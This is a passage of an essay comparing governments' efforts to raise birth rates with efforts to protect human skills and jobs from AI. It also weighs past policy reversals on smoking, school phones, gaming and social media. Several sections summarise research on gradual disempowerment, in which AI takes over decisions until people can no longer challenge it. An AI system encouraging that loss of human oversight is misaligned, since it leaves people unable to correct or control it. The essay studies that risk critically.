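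Other researchers have questioned whether AI caused this. Software job postings in the United States began to fall in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and a firm short of money may cut junior programmers before other junior staff. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours, and found that chatbots' average effect on both was close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release.

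These findings don't directly contradict the payroll study, because a fall among workers aged 22 to 25 could disappear in an average over all ages. Another study of American firms, by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, also found that firms adopting AI reduced their junior staff by hiring fewer of them, while their senior staff kept growing. But firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring in America, but the evidence doesn't show how much, or whether the effect extends far beyond programming and similar work.

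Students seem to be responding to the job market. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. The two-year fall was 18 per cent, which implies a fall of about 7 per cent in the first year, so the decline is speeding up. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly.

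The enrolment figures do not show why students chose other subjects, although newspapers link the decline to AI. Students could be avoiding computing because AI has taken the jobs, because they expect it to, or because technology firms are hiring less for other reasons. Graduate enrolment in the field fell by 27 per cent over the same two years, and stricter visa rules may explain part of that fall, since many graduate students come from abroad. The number of new computing students in America also roughly halved after the dot-com crash of 2000, then recovered when the jobs came back. Enrolment could recover again if entry-level jobs return.

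### AI as company

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness (*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 404 Media, November 2026).

The survey cannot show whether lonely people turn to AI because they have nobody else to talk to, or whether time spent with AI leaves people with fewer friends. About 93 per cent of those surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, so most young people who use AI companions have not given up human friends. American teenagers were also spending much less time with friends long before AI companions existed.

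Two small trials in the Stanford review found benefits. In one, 134 university students either talked to an AI companion about their social problems every day for two weeks or kept a journal. Those with a companion became more confident dealing with other people. In the other, students who used an AI well-being app for six weeks reported more resilience and less loneliness than those who did not. Both tools were designed to help, and both trials were short, so they provide little evidence about the effects of talking every night for years to a companion designed to prolong the conversation. There is no good evidence yet that AI companions have reduced friendship across a country.

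### What nobody counts each year

No statistics office appears to publish a yearly measure of what people can do without AI. Fan, who looked for a system that could show whether AI use weakens learning across a population, found none. The missing quantity is simple to write down. If *K*₀ is a person's score on a task without AI, and *K*₁ is the same person's unaided score after a period of using it, then

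change in skill = *K*₁ − *K*₀

AI companies have records of millions of conversations, which show what people ask for but not what they can do afterwards. The trials measure *K*₁ and *K*₀ or something close to them, but rarely for more than about a thousand people. Fan claims only that nobody could currently tell whether AI has eroded learning at national scale.

School records do not fill the gap either, because a student who learned from a chatbot may hand in the same essay as one who copied from it. Fan examined a public set of chat records from 181 university students, along with their grades. The students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. But exams differ from assignments in many other ways, so Fan could not attribute the difference to AI. Fan proposes linking the chat records of several thousand consenting students to supervised tests,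 some taken straight afterwards, some after a delay, and some on new kinds of problem.

Some existing tests come closer. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, measures reading, maths and science under supervision, but only every few years. It ran in 2022 and 2025, and the next round, in 2029, will add a test of media and AI literacy. The new test will measure how well pupils use and judge AI, not what they can do without it. The OECD's survey of adult skills runs about once a decade. In the latest round, in 2022 and 2023, average literacy had risen only in Finland and Denmark and had stalled or fallen in the other countries. Few adults were using chatbots by then, so a decline in the next round would not by itself be evidence that AI was the cause.

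It is equally hard to track which tasks people still do themselves. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, but not which tasks their staff have stopped doing. Time-use surveys record how long people spend working, reading or seeing friends. They generally don't record whether someone wrote a letter or school essay alone or had AI write it.

If a government began a yearly index in 2027, it would have no comparable figures from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The first results would already include people who had gone through all of secondary school or university with a chatbot.

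## How far does the comparison between births and AI hold?

The difficulty of raising birth rates is a reason to expect governments to fail at reversing losses to AI only if those losses share the features that made birth rates hard to raise. The table compares the two on seven points. Its last column gives a judgement, not a research finding, about which change a government could reverse more easily.

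| | Falling births | Losses to AI | Easier to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the choice? | Individuals and couples | Individuals, but also employers, schools and hospitals | AI |
| Who gains at first? | Adults with fewer children, who have more money and time | Users who save effort and firms that save wages | Neither |
| How fast does it move? | Over decades | Over years | Births |
| How well can governments measure it? | Very well, every year | Poorly | Births |
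| Can governments restrict it at the source? | Only by limiting contraception and abortion | Partly, through suppliers and institutions | AI |
| Does competition punish those who resist? | Slowly, if at all | Often quickly | Births |
| How long does recovery take? | Three decades or more | Perhaps months for a rusty skill, but decades once its teachers have gone | AI, if governments act early |

The rows are not equally important, so counting them would settle little. The two that probably matter most point in opposite directions. A government can influence AI through the firms that supply it and the institutions that use it, but an employer or country that holds back on AI may lose out to one that does not.

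### Gains now, costs later

A couple with fewer children has more money and time, but other people bear much of the cost. In Europe, public transfers pay for about 74 per cent of what old people consume, according to Weil, and the money comes mostly from the taxes of other people's children. Parents therefore pay to raise future taxpayers but receive only a small part of the benefit. Training has a similar problem. A firm that hires no beginners saves their salaries, but the whole profession is later short of experienced staff.

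A whole country can also gain at first when births fall, because it has fewer children to support and, for a few decades, not many more old people. South Korea's working-age share rose from 46 per cent of the population in 1975 to 64 per cent in 2000, which added about 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in income per person. Weil expects that share to fall by more than a quarter between 2020 and 2050. AI could bring a similar temporary gain, because output can rise while people who trained without it are still there to catch its mistakes.

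Reversing either change brings losses before benefits. Weil compared South Korea's projected future with one in which fertility jumped to replacement level in 2024. With the jump, consumption per person would be lower until the 2050s because there would be more children to support, and a majority of selfish voters would be worse off. Trainees who practise without AI also work more slowly at first, but their employer might benefit within a few years.

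Neither loss is easy to notice in daily life. Japan's fertility fell below replacement level in 1974, but deaths did not exceed births until 2005 and the population did not begin to shrink until 2012. In 1992 the UN projected that the country's fertility rate would rise from 1.5 to 1.7 by 2020, but it fell instead.

Weil argues that nothing in a modern economy pulls fertility towards replacement level. In farming societies, a growing population meant less land per person, so people became poorer, married later and died younger until growth stopped. Human skill may be slightly better protected, since a hospital has a reason to retrain its doctors if they miss cancers whenever the software fails. That reason weakens as the software becomes more reliable.

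### Norms and institutions adjust to the new level

A couple who stop at one child make having one child seem a little more normal to their friends, but have no reason to consider that effect. *Low Fertility Around the World* (Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum, 2026) shows that births can then fall below the level parents would choose together. Competition over schooling can have the same result. If parents judge their child's education against other children's, each family spends more per child and has fewer children, even though all would be better off if everyone spent less. Students who write their own essays may be in a similar position when classmates hand in polished work from a chatbot.

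Studies of migrants show how persistent family norms are. American women whose parents were born abroad have about 0.2 more children for each extra child per woman in their father's country of birth. A German study found a larger effect of 0.5, but another found only 0.15 after allowing for lasting differences between countries of origin.

Institutions shrink too. The number of childcare centres in South Korea fell from about 43,800 in 2013 to 29,000 in 2023. In France, the number of maternity units fell from 1,369 in 1975 to about 460 by the early 2020s. French births fell by only about a tenth over that period, so safety rules and staff shortages probably explain most of the closures. Parents now have to travel further.

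Training posts are the nearest equivalent for AI. Firms that cut junior hiring after adopting AI may find it hard to start training again, because that requires senior people with the time and ability to teach. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over. The skill could then decline before AI can do it well.

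### Where governments have more control over AI

Small families are not a company's product, but AI is, and few enough companies lead AI research for a government to put pressure on them. Seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control that research, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). In June 2025 several Chinese companies switched off their chatbots' photo-recognition features during the national university entrance exam, so that candidates could not photograph the questions and get answers.

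Broader restrictions are easier to evade. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority took action against it at the end of March 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing website, halved for two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more Italians used tools for bypassing censorship. Some developers also publish models that anyone can download and run, and no company can switch those off.

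Governments have more power over institutions than over how people use AI privately. States already make children attend school and doctors pass exams, so they could require some schoolwork and exams to be done without AI by extending existing powers. They have no comparable power over whether people have children.

Measures to raise births can also threaten bodily freedom, as Romania's abortion ban did. *The fertility fallacy* (2025), from UNFPA, the UN's reproductive health agency, adds that people can become less willing to have children when they see policies as undermining their reproductive rights. A rule that trainee doctors must examine a scan before seeing the AI's opinion does not interfere with bodily freedom, but patients could be harmed if the trainee missed something and nobody checked the scan again with AI. A ban on adults using chatbots at home would raise different objections,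 about privacy and free access to information.

Governments can control only part of the problem. They can set the rules for a school exam, but they have little influence over whether someone asks a chatbot to write a letter or confides in one instead of a friend. Those private choices are much more like decisions about whether to have children.

### What makes AI harder to reverse

Competition may push employers to adopt AI in a way that it does not push couples to have fewer children. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that hand over more decisions to AI. The law adds to the pressure because employers must pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety rules for human workers but face few such requirements for AI.

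Governments compete as well. The United States and China both invest in AI partly for military reasons, so either might see limiting its own use as a security risk. A country with few births also becomes weaker, but so slowly that its rivals gain little in any one year.

The pressure to adopt AI may be weaker where it saves little time. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial were not significantly faster with AI, so an employer who had them work without it would have lost little time. But AI improves each year, and a tool that saves no time today may save hours in its next version. Requiring people to practise a task so they can catch the AI's errors also becomes harder to justify as those errors become rarer.

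AI has also spread faster than small families did. Fertility in the United Kingdom fell below replacement level in 1973, so its governments have had more than 50 years to respond. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, most of the young people in Gallup's survey had asked AI for advice. This faster spread gives governments less time to learn what works. But most of today's workers learned their jobs before chatbots existed, so many people could still teach the old skills.

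### Do people want the change undone?

Ester Lazzari and Eva Beaujouan analysed surveys of people aged 42 to 50 in ten low-fertility countries, and report for the Population Council that between a quarter and a half had fewer children than their own ideal. About three-quarters of those with one child or none would have liked more. Difficulty conceiving was an important cause, and Lazzari and Beaujouan recommend helping people to start families earlier.

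UNFPA surveyed about 14,000 people in 14 countries and found that roughly one in five did not expect to have the number of children they wanted, including some who expected to have more.

Other surveys make the gap between ideal and actual family size look larger than it is. Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children* compares an average ideal of 2.7 children with a birth rate of 1.6. But the ideal is for families in general, and the birth rate covers a single year. American women born in 1975 had 2.16 children on average, so the gap for them is about 0.5 rather than 1.1.

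Closing the gap would help but would not bring low-fertility countries back to replacement level. *How many babies do we want?* (John Q, 2026) estimates that better institutions and economic policy might add 0.2 to 0.3 children per woman, which would raise a country's rate from 1.6 to at most 1.9. Some causes of the gap, such as the lack of a stable partner, are largely beyond a government's control.

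The gap can also close because people come to want smaller families. *People in France want fewer children* reports that the average ideal family size fell from 2.7 children in 1998 to 2.3 in 2024. The number of children that women under 30 intended to have fell from 2.5 to 1.9 between 2005 and 2024. Young people now tend to see two children as a maximum, while earlier generations saw two as a minimum. France may not be typical, since *Trends and Levels in Men's and Women's Fertility Goals* finds that ideals and intentions have been fairly stable across low-fertility countries while births declined. But where people do start to want fewer children, governments lose their strongest reason to act, which is that they are helping people get what they want.

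Surveys show that Americans have mixed feelings about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16 per cent expected an improvement. Yet 73 per cent were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. Yijia Shao's Stanford-based survey of 1,500 American workers found that they welcomed automation for 46 per cent of the tasks they were asked about, most often to free up time for more valuable work. Neither survey measured whether people wanted to go back to doing a task unaided, so they provide no direct equivalent of wanted family size.

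The comparison probably holds better for jobs than for skills. A young programmer who cannot find a first job wants something employers are not offering, much as a couple may want a child they cannot afford. Someone who lets a chatbot write their letters could stop tomorrow, and may regret losing the skill without wanting it back enough to practise. Those who never learned to write well may not miss the skill at all. If so, policies to protect beginners' jobs would have more public support than policies to limit the use of convenient AI tools, and support for protecting skills would weaken as the people who remember having them grow old.

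### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

In *Our Big Oops*, Robin Hanson argues that cultural norms can now drift in harmful directions for a long time, and he considers low fertility the most plausible example. He thinks cultures improve through natural selection, which needs many different cultures and some way for harmful ones to fail. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. Today a single elite culture dominates the world and changes fast, and cultures hardly ever die out.

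If Hanson is right, a baby bonus treats one symptom of cultural drift. *How Fix Cultural Drift?* accepts that fertility has plausible, concrete remedies but finds the drift much harder to stop. *Nature, Culture, Or Law?* argues that law can still help. A law needs enough cultural support to be passed and to survive, but it can work with less support than persuasion alone would need. Hanson suggests, for example, giving parents a right to a share of their children's future taxes, which they could sell. The Soviet maternity benefit in the Baltics fits the view that culture matters, because it raised births mainly among women from religious homes.

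Hanson argues that competition still works well for technology and business practices, which are easy to vary, but poorly for norms that everyone shares. So if a bank loses money because its staff can't spot the AI's mistakes, its rivals should learn from this. But if a whole society stops expecting adults to write for themselves, there may be no rival society left to show what it has lost.

One objection concerns who decides that a change is harmful. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish, who have many children, eventually replaced today's liberal societies, selection would be working as it should. The loss would be bad only by the standards of the culture that disappeared. Hanson replied that he does want to protect what people value in their present culture. That answer is enough for policy, since voters may protect a skill simply because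 they value it, but it makes the theory a less neutral diagnosis.

The evidence for how slowly cultures now correct themselves is also thin. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* suggests that correcting a mistake once took about 50 years and would now take about 275. Hanson got this figure by asking five language models and taking a middle estimate, so it is little more than a guess.

Weil gives reasons to doubt that the decline would be so disastrous. A population shrinking steadily by 2 per cent a year would consume between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent less per person than a stable one, which is a serious loss but not a collapse. Weil also thinks that rich governments could raise fertility to replacement level for less than a major war costs the economy, though current voters may not want to pay for it. No government has tested this, and Stone's more recent estimate of the cost for the United States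 is considerably higher than Weil's.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also criticises the gradual disempowerment argument, but for leaving out the social mechanisms that could slow or redirect the loss of human power. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make people weaker but, in Jedlička's view, none that would help them recover. Jedlička expects organised resistance, conflict and different outcomes in different countries.

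The history of machinery offers some support. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may organise better than earlier machine-breakers did. Public fear could also change the course of AI before the most advanced systems arrive, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

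Unlike falling birth rates, AI produces identifiable losers and has identifiable suppliers they can resist. Nobody lost a job because the neighbours had one child instead of three, and there was no factory owner to strike against. But resistance to AI is more likely over jobs than over skills, because a student who never learned to write an argument has no obvious grievance. Jedlička also accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

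Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They argue that firms profiting from AI will use their wealth to win support for replacing people, and that workers lose the power to strike once machines can do their jobs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside governments. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and delegate more to AI. People then lose the ability to do the work themselves, and eventually can no longer challenge the AI's decisions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the central loop mathematically, with an AI adviser whose influence on a person can grow. A mathematical model can show that this process is possible, but not that people would fail to resist it.

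Jedlička expects the European Union's tradition of protecting workers, China's political control and America's lighter regulation to take AI in different directions. The record on births is a reason for caution about this prediction, because fertility fell to low levels under very different institutions, from Sweden's parental leave to China's birth limits. However, those governments were trying to influence private decisions about family life, while European rules on AI apply to workplaces and schools. If those rules make a difference, young Europeans should keep more entry-level jobs and stronger unaided skills than young Americans over the next decade. Checking this would require testing those skills in both places.

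## Have governments reversed other habits that technology brought?

Birth rates are only one test of whether a state can undo a slow change, and perhaps an unusually hard one. Governments have also tried to reduce smoking, phone use in schools, online gaming and children's use of social media. Sweden is bringing printed books back into classrooms, and aviation regulators want airline pilots to keep flying by hand. A fall in a habit counts as a reversal only if people did not move the habit to another place or product.

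### Smoking fell for more than fifty years

Cigarettes became a mass habit after machines began rolling them cheaply in the 1880s. In 1965, the year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, 42 per cent of American adults smoked. By 2023 about 11 per cent did. Britain's rate fell from 45 per cent in 1974 to about 12 per cent in 2023. The American rate fell by an average of only about half a percentage point a year, so progress would have been hard to see in any single year.

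Many measures helped reduce smoking. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio starting in 1971. Federal and state governments raised tobacco taxes repeatedly, and they banned smoking first on aircraft and later in many workplaces, restaurants and bars. In 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying cigarettes to 21.

Some of the best evidence that policy mattered comes from California, where voters approved Proposition 99 in 1988. It raised the tax on a pack of cigarettes by 25 cents from January 1989 and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. The economist Alberto Abadie and two colleagues compared California with a blend of other states where cigarette sales had followed a similar path before 1989, the method Stone later used for child benefits. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the blend. They had fallen from about 90 packs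 to about 42, so the programme explains a little over half of the fall, and the rest would probably have happened anyway. The gap was small at first and widened over the decade. These figures cover only taxed sales in California, so they leave out packs that Californians bought in other states.

Economists generally find that a 10 per cent rise in price reduces cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4 per cent. A tobacco tax also raises money, whereas a child benefit costs more as more children are born, so a finance ministry has much less reason to abandon the tax.

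Some nicotine use moved from cigarettes to e-cigarettes. In 2019 more than a quarter of American high-school students had vaped in the previous month, although that share has since fallen below a tenth. But adult smoking had already fallen to about 20 per cent by 2007, when e-cigarettes were just reaching American shops, so most of the decline in smoking was a true reversal.

### Phones locked away in American schools

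By 2026 about two-thirds of US states had passed laws limiting pupils' phone use at school. Nearly 5,000 schools use fabric pouches, made by the company Yondr, that keep phones magnetically locked away from arrival until the end of the day. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared schools that adopted the pouches with similar schools that did not.

In schools that adopted phone pouches, teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 per cent. Location signals from phones on school grounds fell by about 30 per cent by the third year. That figure understates the fall in students' phone use, because it also counts adults' phones and phones that were switched on but not in use.

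The effects on the pupils were much smaller. In the first year suspensions rose by about 16 per cent and pupils' well-being fell by 0.2 standard deviations. By the second year the rise in discipline problems had faded and well-being was 0.16 standard deviations higher than it would have been without the pouches. But few schools have had pouches for long, so the recovery may partly reflect differences between early and late adopters.

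Average test scores hardly changed over three years, and Allcott and colleagues can rule out a gain of more than 0.008 standard deviations. High-school maths scores improved slightly, by about 0.9 percentile points, and middle schools did slightly worse. The pouches had almost no effect on attendance, and the researchers found little evidence of better attention in class or less online bullying.

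Earlier studies, summarised by Allcott and colleagues, found mixed results. School phone bans raised test scores in England, especially among weaker pupils, but similar bans had no academic effect in Sweden. Bans in Rio de Janeiro and Spain were associated with better results, and in Norway girls' grades rose and pupils had fewer mental health consultations. In a Florida district that told students to keep phones out of sight, scores rose by about 0.6 percentile points in the second year. Even the favourable American results are small, and the pouch study is more informative about strict bans in the United States because it covers schools across the country.

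American educators report more benefit from phone restrictions than the data show. In an EdWeek (2026) survey of 596 teachers, principals and district leaders, about two-thirds said the restrictions had improved learning, behaviour, mental health and engagement. Some of this benefit may be real, since test scores do not measure how pleasant a classroom is to teach in. But people who have just enforced a demanding rule may also want to believe that it worked.

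A 2025 study by Victoria Goodyear of the University of Birmingham and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools, some with strict phone rules and some with relaxed ones. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but their use over the whole day was not clearly lower, and their mental well-being was no better. The study compared schools at one point in time, so other differences between them could be hiding an effect. Still, it suggests that a school ban reduces phone use at school but has little effect on the rest of the day.

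### Sweden buys textbooks again

Swedish schools adopted digital devices rapidly from around 2010. In 2023 the government changed course and set aside 658 to 755 million kronor a year ($70 million to $80 million) through 2025 for printed teaching materials, according to The Daily Star's *Swedish schools turn back to paper amid worries over digital impact*. That is about $50 a year for each of the roughly 1.6 million children in preschool and compulsory school. According to Open Magazine's *Why Is Sweden Ditching Screens for Books, and What Happens Next?*, the grants so far total more than 2.1 billion kronor, and a new curriculum is due in 2028.

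Sweden's government also removed the requirement that preschools use digital tools. It declined to carry out a national digital strategy its education agency proposed for 2023 to 2027, according to the OECD's *Policy considerations for digital learning and school disciplinary climate and safety*. The shift is partial, because digital skills and equal access to technology remain guiding principles for the country's schools.

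The government was responding to a review it had commissioned from neuroscientists and child health experts, who concluded that relying heavily on devices could harm concentration and that print may be better for learning. The debate intensified in December 2023, when PISA results showed that Sweden's reading and maths scores had fallen steeply between 2018 and 2022. But scores fell in many countries over those years, which included the pandemic, so devices may not have been the main cause.

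There is no good evaluation of Sweden's return to books yet. The policy applied to every school from about the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. The money also went mostly to younger pupils, while PISA tests 15-year-olds. A child who started school at seven in 2023 will turn 15 in 2031, so the first PISA round to include pupils taught this way from the start will probably be in 2033.

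Sweden's reversal was easier than most because the state had encouraged the original change. It could stop requiring tablets and start paying for books without persuading millions of families. The grants do little to change what Swedish children read at home.

### Pilots who must still fly by hand

Airline pilots usually hand over to the autopilot soon after take-off, and a long-haul crew may land only a few times a month. The danger of so little practice at flying by hand became widely known in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

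American rules had long required airline pilots to make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let crews fly by hand more often. It also ordered airlines to provide new simulator training by 2019, including hand-flown arrivals and recovery from a stall.

In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach in a simulator without automation. Long-haul pilots followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted a pilot's accuracy better than total flying experience did.

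In an experiment published in 2014, Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand had declined only a little. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map or noticing that an instrument had failed. Practice at the controls may therefore not maintain the skills that decline most.

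No study seems to have measured whether the FAA's rules improved these skills across the industry. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was not well positioned to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The rules are closer to prevention than reversal, because they aim to preserve a skill that crews rarely use and nobody expects pilots to give up the autopilot. They can preserve it because a pilot who fails a simulator check can't carry passengers until retrained.

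### China's limits on online gaming

In November 2019 China limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online games on weekdays and three hours on holidays, and banned play between 10 pm and 8 am. Since September 2021 it has allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, according to the technology site TechSpot.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues tested the 2019 limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (2023), using anonymised records from Unity, an American company whose software runs many games. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play and 2.4 billion player profiles, as Shen reported in the South China Morning Post. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. After the limits came in, an account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in any given week as before. The researchers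 had decided in advance that only a doubling or halving would matter in practice, so they did not treat this as a real increase. They got similar results for the tighter 2021 rules.

This is weaker evidence against the limits than the size of the data suggests. The records did not show players' ages, and most players were probably adults. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of playing time on its Chinese games in September 2020, when the 2019 limits were already in force. Halving minors' playing time would reduce the total by only about 3 per cent, which ordinary growth in adult gaming could easily hide. Zendle and colleagues also had no comparison group of players unaffected by the limits.

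By September 2021 Tencent's figure for minors had dropped to 0.7 per cent. Children may have been playing much less, or they may have moved to accounts registered to adults. PC Gamer's *China's gaming restrictions are an 'ineffective policy' that hasn't cut playtime* gives the example of a child using an uncle's account, and Tencent had begun using face recognition that summer to catch children playing on adults' accounts at night. The limits almost certainly reduced play on children's own accounts, but how much they reduced children's gaming overall is unknown.

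### Australia's first year without under-16 accounts

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that do not comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty. Children can still look at content that does not require an account.

The regulator surveyed more than 4,000 children and parents just before the ban and about 1,000 of them three months later. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, a drop of about a fifth. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) adds that the share using social media with or without an account fell from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, a drop of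 only about a twentieth.

Few children who kept an account needed a parent's help or software that hides a user's location. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18 per cent said it had estimated their age wrongly, and 37 per cent had listed themselves as 16 or older.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, much as the baby bonus studies compared births on either side of a cut-off date. Three months into the ban, social media use among the 408 teenagers showed no clear jump at 16, and more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms.

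But the study could detect only a very large effect, because Barnes and colleagues had planned for a sample big enough to pick up a difference between 45 and 90 per cent in daily use. The simple figures point the opposite way from their main result, with daily use falling from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rising from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. Comparing teenagers on either side of their 16th birthday may also miss a real effect if 16-year-olds use social media less because their 15-year-old friends have left.

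Researchers from James Cook University and Deakin University ran a later survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Fifty-seven had lost an account because of the ban, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, but the result fits the two larger surveys.

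Some activity moved elsewhere. Children told eSafety that they were using messaging apps and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the regulator does not count as restricted, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent. Children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, according to Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*. Parents also seemed to know less, as the share who were unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 per cent.

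Perceptions changed more than use did. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 per cent, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. In the model by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, a phone's appeal to a teenager depends partly on how many friends are using theirs, so if children believe that others are leaving social media, more of them may leave.

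The government had also hardly begun to enforce the ban in its first year. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it removed more than 1.5 million accounts, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia’s social media ban* (2026). But in March the regulator, eSafety, raised concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. The government then proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said it would take the five platforms to court, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). So far the ban has not reversed children's use of social media, but it could if the courts make the platforms check ages properly.

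### Testing the successes against the failures

| Case | What changed | Period | True reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking in the United States | 42% of adults to about 11% | 1965–2023 | Yes, with some later movement to vaping |
| Phones in American schools | 61% of students using phones in class to 13% | Up to three years | Yes, but only during school hours |
| Printed schoolbooks in Sweden | State pays for books again; effect on learning unknown | Since 2023 | Yes, of the state's own policy |
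| Manual flying by airline pilots | More practice required; effect on skill not measured | Since 2013 | No, the aim is to prevent a loss |
| Online gaming by Chinese minors | No fall in heavy play across all ages | Since 2019 | Not shown, and some play moved to adults' accounts |
| Social media accounts of Australian under-16s | 52% with an account to 42% | First three months | Not so far, and some activity moved to other services |

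Policies on smoking and school phones have the clearest results, and in both cases somebody could check what people were doing. American shops that sell cigarettes must check a young buyer's age, and a teacher can see whether a phone pouch is shut. Control over the supplier is not enough to know what users are doing. China has very strong control over its games companies and ties accounts to legal identities, but a company still can't tell who is playing unless it checks the player's face.

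A rule that covers a whole group of friends at once should be easier to follow, because nobody who complies is left out. The pouches do this within a school. Australia's law was meant to do it for every child under 16, but a child who gives up an account still misses out when most of their friends keep theirs. A rule therefore solves the coordination problem only if it changes what most of the group does. Such a rule is not always necessary, since the United States never banned adults from smoking and its smoking rate still fell by about three-quarters.

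Steady price rises reduced smoking, but if prices rise too far, buyers turn to illegal sellers. Australia made its cigarettes among the most expensive in the world, and by 2025 official estimates put illegal sales at around half of the tobacco market. Smoking there had continued to fall, but each further price rise now pushes more buyers towards smugglers. Social media and many online games are free to use, so a government would have to introduce a price before it could raise one. Baby bonuses also worked through price, by lowering the cost of having children, and they usually raised births by only a few per cent.

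The support of the people who must change their behaviour matters more than the support of the public as a whole. About two-thirds of Australian parents backed the ban both before it began and three months later, but their children mostly kept their accounts. American students tended to oppose the pouches, but phone use still fell because the school did not need their agreement. Nobody can supervise adults who smoke at home, so it helped that about two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit. Even this kind of support is not enough, because most Europeans say that two children are ideal and have fewer.

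It is harder to tell whether more persistence would have helped governments trying to raise births. American smoking took nearly sixty years to fall by three-quarters, but Japan has been trying to raise births since 1990, and its fertility rate is lower than when it began. China has restricted young people's gaming since the early 2000s without clear evidence that they play less. Governments also tend to persist with measures that seem to be working, so success can cause a long campaign as well as result from one. Each fall in smoking probably made the next one easier, because fewer voters smoked and so fewer objected to another tax or ban. Falling births may instead weaken support for family benefits, because fewer voters are parents who gain from them.

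With both smoking and school phones, governments also wanted people to do less of something. Removing a habit does not guarantee that whatever it displaced will return. In the American schools, phones largely disappeared from lessons, but test scores, attendance and reported attention did not improve much. Pronatalist governments want people to do more of something demanding, as do regulators who want pilots to practise manual flying. But pilots practise as part of a paid job, and the regulator can make practice a condition of keeping that job. No democratic government has comparable power over couples deciding whether to have a child.

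## Which policies could protect human skill and participation?

Nearly all government measures on AI and human skills so far are preventive. Governments are trying to keep pupils writing and get beginners hired before a loss becomes permanent, whereas most pronatalist policy began after births had fallen. Few of the AI measures are more than two years old, so predictions about their effects are mostly inferred from how policy has affected births and other habits. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

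### Paying firms to take on beginners

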